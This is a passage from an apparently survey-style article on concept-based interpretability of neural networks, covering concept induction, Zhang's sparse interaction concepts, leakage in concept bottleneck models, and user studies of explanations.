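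The ontology defines the types through familiar concepts. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a freight wagon contains only other shapes. A freight train has at least two freight wagons. A long train has at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length. A train belongs to type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train.

For each concept, the researchers used 800 labelled pictures to train a small "mapping network" to detect it from the main network's activations. A mapping network is similar to a linear probe, but some had hidden layers and could combine the activations in more complicated ways. The researchers then searched for the activations that mattered most and limited the mapping networks to those. Across 12 combinations of concept and network, the reduced mapping networks were 93% to 99% accurate and used about 5% of the available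 activations on average. One detected "war train" with 99.3% accuracy from four of 10,480 activations.

Concepts that help to define a network's type were generally the easiest to detect. Whether a train had an open-roofed wagon was irrelevant to all three types, and no mapping network could learn it from the activations. One exception was the network for type C, which carried information about long trains even though being long is not part of the definition of type C. This was probably because most of the type C trains in the pictures happened to be long.

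A reasoning program then combined the detected concepts with the ontology. In one picture, the mapping networks detected a long train and a freight train but no passenger train. The program could derive "long freight train" from these and then "type B", giving a short justification that a person can check. The researchers tested 1,000 pictures for each of the three networks. Every justification the program found used only correctly detected concepts in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of the pictures, respectively.

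"Correct" here means true of the picture. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that the justifications describe how a network might plausibly have reached its answer, which may not be how it did. Because the definitions are right by construction, true concepts can lead only to the true type. If a network wrongly labels a train type B, no correct justification for that label exists, even though explanations would be most useful for mistakes. The method is good at showing why a train belongs to a type, but testing whether the type B network depends on its information about freight wagons would require erasing that information and checking whether the label changes.

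### Searching for a description that fits a unit

*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called concept induction. The method takes two sets of examples and some background knowledge, and searches for a logical description that covers as much as possible of one set and as little as possible of the other. The background knowledge in this paper was a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia.

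The classifier, a version of ResNet-50, sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets. It was trained on about 6,200 pictures and correctly classified about 86% of the pictures held back from training. The researchers examined the 64 units of a late layer. For each unit, they put photographs that produced at least 80% of its highest activation in one set and those that produced 20% or less in another. People had already listed the objects in every photograph, and the program looked up these objects in the hierarchy. The best description was "crosswalk" for one unit and "footboard and chain", a small logical formula, for another.

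The researchers then searched Google Images for new pictures matching each description. They counted a description as confirmed if at least 80% of the matching pictures activated the unit. This confirmed 20 of the 64 descriptions. They ran the same test on names from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, and from GPT-4, an older language model, which received lists of the objects in the photographs. The test confirmed 8 names from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4. The table shows, for three of the units, the percentage of matching pictures that activated the unit and, after the slash, the percentage of other pictures that did.

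| Unit | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk: 89 / 29 | Restaurants: 32 / 34 | Street scene: 92 / 30 |
| 34 | Left foot, mouth: 21 / 49 | Microwave: 4 / 50 | Eyeglasses: 65 / 45 |
| 49 | Footboard, chain: 89 / 67 | Bedroom: 96 / 56 | Bedroom: 96 / 36 |

"Crosswalk" is a good description of unit 1, but confirmation is a weak test because it ignores pictures that don't match the description. "Building" passed because 89% of matching pictures activated its unit, although 72% of the other pictures did too. In a further test on new pictures, 19 of the 20 confirmed units, all but "building", had significantly higher activations for matching pictures than for others. Dalal and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest reporting how often each unit responds to things outside its description. Counting only strong activations helps, since only 1.5% of other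 pictures brought the crosswalk unit above 40% of its maximum.

The program's own score was a poor guide to success. It measures the share of photographs that a description sorts correctly, and it was at least 0.96 for every unit. One description, "paper towels and jar", scored 0.999, yet none of the 87 new pictures activated the unit. This is probably because a description can score well just by fitting few photographs when few activate the unit. If 5 of 1,000 photographs activate a unit, a description that fits none of the 1,000 still sorts 99.5% of them correctly.

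GPT-4's better result needs qualifying because many of its names, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen", are the classifier's own labels. They may well be accurate, but saying that a scene is a bedroom because the bedroom unit is active explains very little. "Footboard" would explain more if it fitted the unit better. People still found GPT-4's names easier to understand than those from concept induction, and names written by people were better than either.

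In a signed review for the journal, Luca Bergamin found it strange that only one of six network designs did well on new pictures. Another design scored 80% on its training pictures but 46% on others. The researchers replied that the chosen network was accurate enough for a study of explanations. Bergamin still thought the training might have gone wrong in ways nobody had checked, but he didn't ask for changes.

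### A few large interactions

A research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the much bolder claim that trained networks in general encode a small number of symbolic concepts. The group divides an input into parts, such as regions of a picture, hides every possible combination of them, and calculates which combinations have an effect of their own. This method doesn't start with a list of concepts or with single units. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the combinations with large effects as concepts in a symbolic graph that explains the network's output.

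Let *v*(*T*) be the network's score for "zebra" when only the parts in *T* are visible. The group usually measures the score in log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50% and 4 means about 98%. The interaction of a set of parts *S* is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, including the empty one and *S* itself. A subset counts positively if it leaves out an even number of the parts in *S*, and negatively if it leaves out an odd number. Suppose the parts are "stripes" and "hooves":

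| Visible parts | Score *v* | Interaction *I* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Hooves | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Stripes and hooves | 4 | 4 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 |

Together, the stripes and hooves add 2.5 to the score beyond what each adds alone. The group describes this as an AND because hiding either part removes the 2.5. Hiding the hooves, for instance, removes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 and leaves a score of 1. All the interactions among the visible parts always sum exactly to the score.

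Ten parts have 1,024 subsets and so 1,024 interactions. The group claims that only a few of these are large, a property it calls sparsity. If so, a short list of ANDs would approximate the network's outputs for every partly hidden version of the picture.

An OR rule takes many terms to describe this way. Suppose any one of three blue patches is enough to raise the score for "sky" by 1, and further patches add nothing. The formula gives each patch an interaction of 1, each pair −1 and the trio 1, so one rule becomes seven terms. With ten patches, it becomes 1,023 terms. Later versions of the method therefore also include OR terms, each of which takes effect when at least one of its parts is visible.

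### What the proof assumes and what the experiments found

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that the interactions must be sparse under three conditions:

1. Interactions among more than a certain number of parts are zero.
2. The score, averaged over all ways of showing a given number of parts, does not fall as the number of visible parts rises.
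3. This average does not drop too steeply as parts are hidden. With *m*′ of *m* parts still visible, it must be at least (*m*′/*m*)<sup>*p*</sup> times its earlier value, for some positive constant *p*.

If *p* is 1, halving the number of visible parts can at most halve the average score. If *p* is 2, the score can drop to a quarter. Under these conditions, the number of large interactions among *k* parts, out of *n* parts in all, is at most of the order of

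$$\frac{n^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta|}$$

Here τ is the size at which an interaction counts as large, δ is a correction to the exponent, and η is the fraction of the interactions' total strength that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. The number of combinations of *k* parts grows roughly as *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is far faster when *p* is small. If the interactions nearly cancel, η is close to zero and the guarantee is weak.

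The researchers checked the conditions on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and *p* was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models averaged 29 to 51 large interactions out of 1,024, while the proof's upper limit was about 180 to 290. Sentences that broke the second condition averaged only somewhat more, 43 to 80, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but evidently not necessary.

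Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, replaced the three conditions with two. The average score must rise with the number of visible parts, and the amount each extra part adds must not change suddenly. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, and also tested language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. Depending on the model, an input had on average 10 to 79 large interactions out of about 2,000 possible ANDs and ORs. The 100 largest reproduced the scores of all the partly hidden versions with an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

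### Is it more than arithmetic?

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains that the same formula works for any function that assigns a number to each combination of present and absent parts, even a table of random numbers. The exact match between the interactions and the score is therefore no evidence for the claim. The evidence has to come from sparsity and from whether the large interactions behave like concepts.

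Zhang's group raised this objection itself. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) asked whether the interactions were only a "mathematical game". They argued that real concepts should recur in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task. For most of their networks, a list of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the large ones in individual inputs. Two networks shared 50% to 95% of their large interactions, with the highest overlap among the strongest. Random selections overlapped by less than 5%. When they trained networks on data with many wrong labels, the interactions recurred much less often.

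These results are the best support for the claim, because arithmetic alone would not produce them. They show that the interactions reflect regularities a network has learned. A third test, of whether an interaction usually pushes the score in the same direction, provides weaker evidence. The average was generally above 0.8, but the lowest possible value is 0.5.

Sparsity also depends partly on how researchers look for it. Zhang and colleagues go beyond the formula above by using a program to search for the set of ANDs and ORs with the smallest total strength that matches every score within a small tolerance. According to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), an extraction method of this general kind gives sparser results than the original formula. Looking for the shortest adequate description is reasonable, and no search could compress random numbers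 this far. But the length of the list depends on the tolerance and the kinds of term allowed as well as on the network.

The plain formula can magnify small errors in the scores, which is a good reason for the group not to rely on it. An interaction among ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. If each score has a random error of about 0.1, the interaction is typically off by 0.1 × √1,024 = 3.2, more than the interaction of 2.5 between stripes and hooves in the example. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) states that small noise can significantly change the interactions, especially those among many parts, and describes a step that estimates and removes the noise.

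Kang, Butler and colleagues at Berkeley found the same weakness. In *SPEX* (2025), they report that their earlier program for finding AND interactions failed in practice because it amplified noise. They switched to terms based on XOR, which depend on whether the number of hidden parts in a set is odd or even. In the zebra example, one can start at 1.375, then add 1.125 if the stripes are visible or subtract it if they aren't, and do the same with 0.875 for the hooves. The last step is to add 0.625 if both or neither are visible, or subtract it if only one is. The total is 0 for neither, 1 for stripes alone, 0.5 for hooves alone and 4 for both, the same as with the ANDs.

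Kang, Butler and colleagues find that the outputs of large models are often sparse in these terms too. This is a serious problem for the stronger reading of Zhang and colleagues' claim. Hardly anyone would conclude that a network has the concept "an even number of stripes and hooves", so a short list of ANDs is not enough to show that it has the concept "stripes and hooves" either. Zhang and colleagues concede that other descriptions are possible and that their ANDs and ORs are not fully equivalent to what the network computes. They now recommend their description as an "analytical lens", which is easier to defend than their earlier claims about concepts.

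A formula can use a tiny fraction of the possible terms and still be far too long for anyone to read. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, examined two language models and a breast cancer classifier, each with about 20 inputs. A nearly perfect fit took up to a few thousand AND terms, out of about a million possible ones. Even the 100 terms that suffice for a photograph with ten parts make a much longer description than "striped and horse-shaped".

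### Which parts, and hidden how

The scores depend on what counts as a part. For their main tests on photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided the activity of an early layer into a grid of 25 blocks. Testing every combination of hidden and visible blocks would take more than 33 million runs per photograph, so they varied only the ten blocks with the highest average activation and left the other 15 visible. "No parts visible" therefore meant that 15 blocks were still visible, and the interactions explain only what the ten chosen blocks added.

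Hiding part of a picture, like shuffling it, can add features as well as remove them. For example, a network might respond to black squares on a zebra's white flank as it would to stripes. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) points out that the interactions depend on what replaces the hidden part. Zhang's group replaces the block's activity with a fixed baseline instead of painting over the photograph, but a different baseline could still give different interactions.

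A combination of blocks is also not a named concept. "Blocks 7, 12 and 13" may contain half a flank, an ear and some grass, and someone has to look at them and decide what they have in common. In the next photograph, the zebra stands elsewhere and the same blocks contain something different. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether interactions recur across pictures, they used parts that people had marked and named, and took only the combinations from the network. In 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, they used nine parts of the head, such as the left eye and the nose, and 100 interactions covered 83% of the large ones in each picture.

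The method also does not show how a network computes its scores. One of the two imaginary zebra recognisers described earlier scores "striped" and "horse-shaped", while the other adds up ten thousand unnamed measurements. If both produced matching scores for every photograph, including every partly hidden one, all their interactions would be identical. Explaining them by their interactions would mean attributing the same concepts to both, although only the first uses concepts.

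## Classifiers built to decide through named concepts

Instead of searching for concepts in a trained network, engineers can build a classifier that has to use them. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One part, *g*, gives the photograph *x* a score for each concept on a list, and the other, *f*, computes the label from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Suppose *f* multiplies the score for "striped" by 4 and the score for "horse-shaped" by 3, adds the results and subtracts 5. The classifier answers "zebra" if the total is above zero. An animal with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 3.6 + 2.4 − 5 = 1.0, so the classifier answers "zebra". A zebra caked in mud might have the same score for "horse-shaped" but only 0.2 for "striped", which lowers the total to −1.8. A person who can make out stripes under the mud can set the "striped" score to 1, which raises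 the total to 1.4. Since the label depends only on the scores, "striped and horse-shaped" ought to be a faithful explanation by design.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Classifiers of this kind existed before 2010, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. In one task, the network identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the other, it graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten features, such as bone spurs, that radiologists use for the same purpose. They compared three ways of training:

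- Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concepts and *f* to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when training is over.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first, then teaches *f* using the scores that *g* produces, errors included.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ favours correct labels over correct concepts.

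The table shows the percentage of errors on birds.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 9.3 (read out with a linear probe) |

The bottleneck therefore lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. On the X-rays, its typical error was no larger than the ordinary network's (0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, compared with 0.44). This makes sense because radiologists base the arthritis grade on the same features the bottleneck uses, whereas 112 attributes may leave out something that distinguishes two species of sparrow.

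### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from their data. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird images, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. No doctors or birdwatchers took part in the simulation, and they would sometimes make the wrong correction.

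Independently trained models gained the most from corrections. In these models, *f* learns from perfect concept labels but normally receives imperfect scores, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains. Correcting the scores gives *f* the kind of input it learned from.

One jointly trained model, with a very small λ, got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concept scores. If each score had represented only the concept it was named for, the corrections should have helped.

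### How information leaks through the decimals

Suppose a bottleneck has to tell plains zebras from Grévy's zebras, and its only concepts are "striped" and "horse-shaped". Both species are both, so the concepts are useless here and the classifier should be right half the time. But *g* could give plains zebras 0.87 for "striped" and Grévy's zebras 0.83, perhaps because of their ears. If *f* computes

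$$100 \times (\text{striped} - 0.85)$$

the result is +2 for a plains zebra and −2 for a Grévy's zebra, and the classifier gives the right species a probability of 0.88 each time. It would report "striped: 0.87" as its reason, although the stripes had nothing to do with the choice.

Joint training encourages this trick. Using the two different scores instead of 0.85 for both species raises the average concept loss by about 0.0003 but lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The trick can also make a correction harmful. If a user sets the score to 1 to confirm that a Grévy's zebra is striped, the result jumps to +15 and the classifier becomes almost certain that the animal is a plains zebra.

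Researchers call this leakage. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for it by training X-ray models with only one concept each. The true value of one of the ten concepts predicted the grade poorly, with a typical error of 0.80. A jointly trained model with only this concept had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 for joint training with all ten, so its single score must have carried far more information than the concept. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those obtained from the true concept value.

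But training the parts separately does not fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained *g* to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so correct answers would not have helped *f* decide whether a digit was odd or even. Yet *f* got 69% right using *g*'s scores, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflect how far each digit is from counting as a 4 or a 5, which gives *f* some information about the digit's identity, even though *g* was not trained to provide it.

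A high rate of correct concepts doesn't rule out leakage either, because scores of 0.83 and 0.87 both count as a correct "yes" even if the difference between them carries other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the classifier uses to reach the label "male".

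A more direct check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and train the model again. The labels then have no connection with the pictures, so a model that really decides through its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its own design passed this check, while LF-CBM, a widely used model whose concepts come from a language model, leaked strongly.

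### What it costs to stop the leak

Rounding every score to yes or no, so that 0.83 and 0.87 both become 1, is the obvious remedy, but it usually lowers accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains that this is partly because the list of concepts may be missing something the label depends on. Models that predict each concept separately also can't learn that some combinations, such as fur and scales, don't occur together.

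Their own version predicts the concepts one at a time, using the earlier answers to help predict later ones. It can also learn a few extra, unnamed concepts in a "side-channel". They report that with these changes, yes-or-no models matched the accuracy of models that use decimals. Users can switch off the side-channel when they need a complete explanation, but they lose the accuracy it added. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues propose keeping the decimals but estimating them by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off.

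Concept scores rounded to yes or no can still carry information beyond the concepts they name. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the pictures. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that also had 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. It also responded well to corrections, because its training penalized naming the wrong species when all 22 attributes had their true values.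 On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species belonged to the same attributes as in the model without the extra units.

This is a strong case for using such models, and it shows that leakage need not ruin corrections, but it is a weaker case for their explanations. The leaky model got about 26 more birds right in every 100, and most of that gain must have come from information that the named attributes don't contain. Five hundred small contributions can also add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a leak-free model with an incomplete list can offer no more. This is true as long as the user knows that the explanation is partial.

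### Does the score follow the concept?

Even a model without leakage might get its score for "blue crown" from something other than the crown. In Margeloiu and colleagues' heatmaps, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. They acknowledge that the heatmap methods may be responsible for these results.

The bird data make such shortcuts easy. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so if most crows in the photographs had black wings, they labelled all crows as black-winged. A network can do well on these labels by recognising the species and then giving that species' usual labels. It would then predict "blue crown" because it had already recognised a blue jay, rather than the other way round.

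*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38,400 generated pictures of birds in which one attribute is wrong for the species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given such a request, so the researchers generated a second bird with a yellow crown at the same time and kept the two pictures similar during the early steps. A program and human checkers then removed the failures. The table's percentages cover 17 attributes the classifiers had learned, except in the last column, which covers all their concepts.

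| | Detects the new attribute | No longer reports the old one | Matches the species' labels on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

(A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score.)

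Bader and colleagues note that all the models detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because most birds lack most attributes and a cautious model will often answer no. One variant detected the new attribute 0.4% of the time and never reported the old one. The middle column is more worrying, because the two standard bottlenecks still reported the old attribute in nearly half of the pictures, although it was gone. On ordinary photographs they also matched the species' labels better than people did, as one would expect from a network that recognises the species first. Labelling each training photograph individually did not solve the problem.

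When CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute from a group, they were right 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 9% for guessing. Many newer bottlenecks get their concept scores from such models, so improving the second part, which turns those scores into a label, won't make their explanations reliable. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, for example, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) replace the usual weighted sum with a curve for each concept, so that a "beak" score can stop mattering once it is high enough. They then look for a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the label whatever the other scores are. They report better results than with sparse weighted sums, but their concept scores still come from comparing pictures with words in CLIP or a similar model.

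### Taking the concepts from a trained network

A list written in advance may contain concepts that don't help with the task or don't appear in the pictures. Language models asked for signs of skin disease have suggested "warm to the touch". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore start from what an ordinary network has already learned:

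1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activity and discard items that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, sees ten pictures that activate an item strongly and ten that don't activate it, and proposes a name for the difference. It may not use the name of a category.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures, 25 at a time.
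4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the original network's features, and a final layer learns to compute the label from the concept scores, using as few concepts as possible.

The researchers include the third step because a name is only a guess about what an item responds to. Training new scores on GPT-4.1's marks ties each score to its name, as far as GPT-4.1 applies the name correctly. Its marks agreed with human labels for bird attributes 69% of the time, or 74% when it saw one picture at a time. Errors in the human labels probably explain some of the disagreement.

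To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total contribution to a category's score. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first four cover 96%, so the count is four. A low count makes explanations shorter and leaves less room for leakage. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when the average count is five.

| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday photographs |
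|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own features | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Language model, with an object detector marking the pictures | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too costly to run |
| Language model, with CLIP scoring the pictures (LF-CBM) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| General concepts found in CLIP | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| No concepts (the original network) | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The new method scored three to seven points below the original network, a much smaller drop than with the other methods. Its concepts may explain only part of this advantage, since GPT-4.1 may also have annotated the images more accurately than the other methods did.

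None of these competing methods used a list of concepts written by people. The closest comparison is Koh and colleagues' human list of 112 bird attributes, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with joint training and almost seven with sequential training, the method used here. But they used a different network and did not limit the number of concepts per decision. Extracted concepts seem to be about as useful for the task as a careful human list, and nobody has to write the list or label the pictures by hand. Their usefulness for the task does not show that they are as easy to understand.

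De Santis and colleagues also tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and having the pictures marked for those phrases instead. One earlier method matched the original network's accuracy with only one or two random phrases per decision. It had searched for each concept only in pictures of the species the concept was assigned to, so "bird pizza" simply identified a species. In the new method, real concepts clearly outperformed random phrases when each decision used three to five, but the advantage disappeared with ten or more. The researchers acknowledge that random phrases still do much better than chance, so a limit of five reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

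Some of the explanations are easy to check. In one photograph, the classifier wrongly labelled a skin lesion "basal cell carcinoma", a type of skin cancer, because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the label.

### Asking other models to rate the explanations

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether people find its explanations good. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare explanations from two bottleneck models for the same picture. Each explanation listed up to five concepts with their contributions. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and there was no majority on 12%.

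The researchers then had five multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, rate each explanation from 1 to 9, and added up the ratings. Where most people preferred one explanation, the totals matched that preference 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 83% where people were unanimous. With ties included, it was 57%, compared with 35% for guessing. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose this scoring method for its agreement with the same human judgements.

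The ratings ranked the classifiers differently than accuracy did. On everyday photographs, the most accurate of five bottlenecks (84%) had the lowest-rated explanations, and the best-rated one was only third in accuracy (75%). But the people and models giving the ratings saw only the picture, the correct label, the classifier's answer and a list of concepts, not how the classifier had reached its answer, so they were judging plausibility. A leaky classifier that reports "striped: 0.87" for a zebra could get an excellent rating. Karadag and colleagues warn that a top ranking doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

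### What follows for ordinary networks

A bottleneck that works, and passes the tests for leakage and substituted attributes, shows that a classifier can do the task through named concepts. An ordinary network may do it differently, and Koh and colleagues found evidence of this. They trained both kinds of model on images in which each bird species was pasted onto its own kind of background, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottlenecks got 48% to 50% wrong. The ordinary network had evidently relied more on the background, so the bottleneck's list of wing colours and beak shapes would have been a misleading account of the ordinary network's answers.

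Bottlenecks built from extracted features are closer to the original network, but they too are new classifiers. Their concept scores come from a layer trained on GPT-4.1's marks, and their accuracy measures how often they are right, not how often they agree with the original network. To test whether the original network relied on "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", someone would have to remove the corresponding feature from that network's activity and see whether its diagnosis changed.

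## Studies of which explanations help their users

A doctor who reads "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" next to a classifier's diagnosis may like the explanation, trust the classifier more, get better at predicting its answers, or make a better diagnosis. Each of these effects can occur without the others, though researchers sometimes treat any one of them as proof that an explanation works. An ecologist who reads that an animal was labeled a zebra "because of the striped coat" might like the explanation and trust her zebra counts more, yet fail to notice that the animal is a horse in a striped blanket.

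### What people like

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 of its users for an hour each and showed them four kinds of explanation. The first was a heatmap, the second a set of similar photographs, and the third a list of concepts, such as "long beak", with a number for each. The fourth, called "prototypes", drew boxes around parts of the user's bird and matched each to part of a bird in another photograph.

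Fourteen of the 20 users chose prototypes as their favourite, and most also liked the concepts. They said that both resembled the way birdwatchers teach one another, by pointing out a few parts. Opinions of heatmaps were the most mixed, and many users complained that these just highlighted the whole bird. Birdwatchers found the concept "white body" too general, since they use words like "wingbar", and one user had no idea whether a concept score of 1.7 was good. Another liked prototypes because they avoided language altogether. These users evidently wanted explanations in terms of parts, though not necessarily in words.

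The explanations were mock-ups, because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model. The interviews show which formats people like, but faithfulness to the model could not have influenced their choice. Some users raised the issue themselves. Two asked whether the app would really recognise the concepts before the species, and another worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would mislead people who were still learning.

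Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella compared levels of explanation directly in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*. They collected 48 questionnaires from software engineering researchers, 29 about handwritten 5s that a network misread and 19 about positive film reviews that a network classified as negative. Each questionnaire covered ten errors. The high-level explanation gave measured features of the whole input: brightness, slant and gaps in the stroke for a digit, and numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs for a review. The low-level explanations, from integrated gradients and LIME, marked the pixels, regions or words that most affected the network's output. For each error, respondents selected every explanation that made sense as a cause, or none. The table shows how often they selected each, as a percentage of answers.

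| | Misread digits | Misjudged reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured features (high level) | 24 | 39 |
| Integrated gradients (low level) | 30 | 66 |
| LIME (low level) | 22 | 32 |
| None of them | 37 | 13 |

Overall, the experts rejected all three explanations in 28% of cases. For digits, the two levels often complemented each other. Experts accepted both the measured features and the heatmap from integrated gradients in 24 answers, only the features in 36, and only the heatmap in 58. One 5 had a rounded, nearly closed top that made it look like a 9. The heatmap highlighted the strokes responsible, and 23 of the 29 experts selected it, while only five selected the features. None of the three features described a loop, so the high-level explanation may have failed because it used too few features.

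The result for reviews doesn't really favor explanations without concepts, because the smallest parts of a review are words, and a reader who sees "stupid" highlighted already knows what it means. The study also measured only plausibility, since the experts could not check what had caused each error.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, give an example in which 37 concepts explain the label "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 to the label's score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the list continues down to a flower, which subtracts 0.1. To find out how many concepts people can handle, the researchers recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of scenes. Participants with concept explanations ticked the concepts they could see, the page calculated a score for each of four possible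 labels, and the participants then chose the label they thought the classifier had given. Another group did the task with example pictures for each label instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the photograph that people recognised (%) | 71.7 | 61.0 | 56.8 | – |
| Median time per photograph (seconds) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
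| Correct predictions of the classifier's label (%) | 64.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 60.0 |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Concepts took longer to use than example pictures and were hardly any better for predicting the label. For the concept groups, the prediction counted in the last row is the label that scored highest based on the concepts the participant ticked. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would have produced the classifier's label, so every error came from people missing a concept or seeing one that wasn't there. Even a formula that matches the classifier is therefore of limited use to people who can't reliably recognize the concepts in it.

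Participants were offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and told that longer ones matched the classifier more often. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their abilities, because nobody tried the task with 64 concepts and recognition had already fallen at 16. Still, Koh and colleagues' list of 112 bird attributes is too long to show anyone in full.

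In other crowdsourced experiments, people estimated a model's predictions more accurately when explanations balanced coarse and fine detail. For a zebra, "four-legged animal" would be too coarse to rule out a horse, while a description of one stripe on the left hind leg would be too specific to help with the next photograph.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people recruited online to predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, either with or without heatmaps. They then predicted its answers to seven new photographs, this time without heatmaps. The usefulness of a method is

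$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without them}}$$

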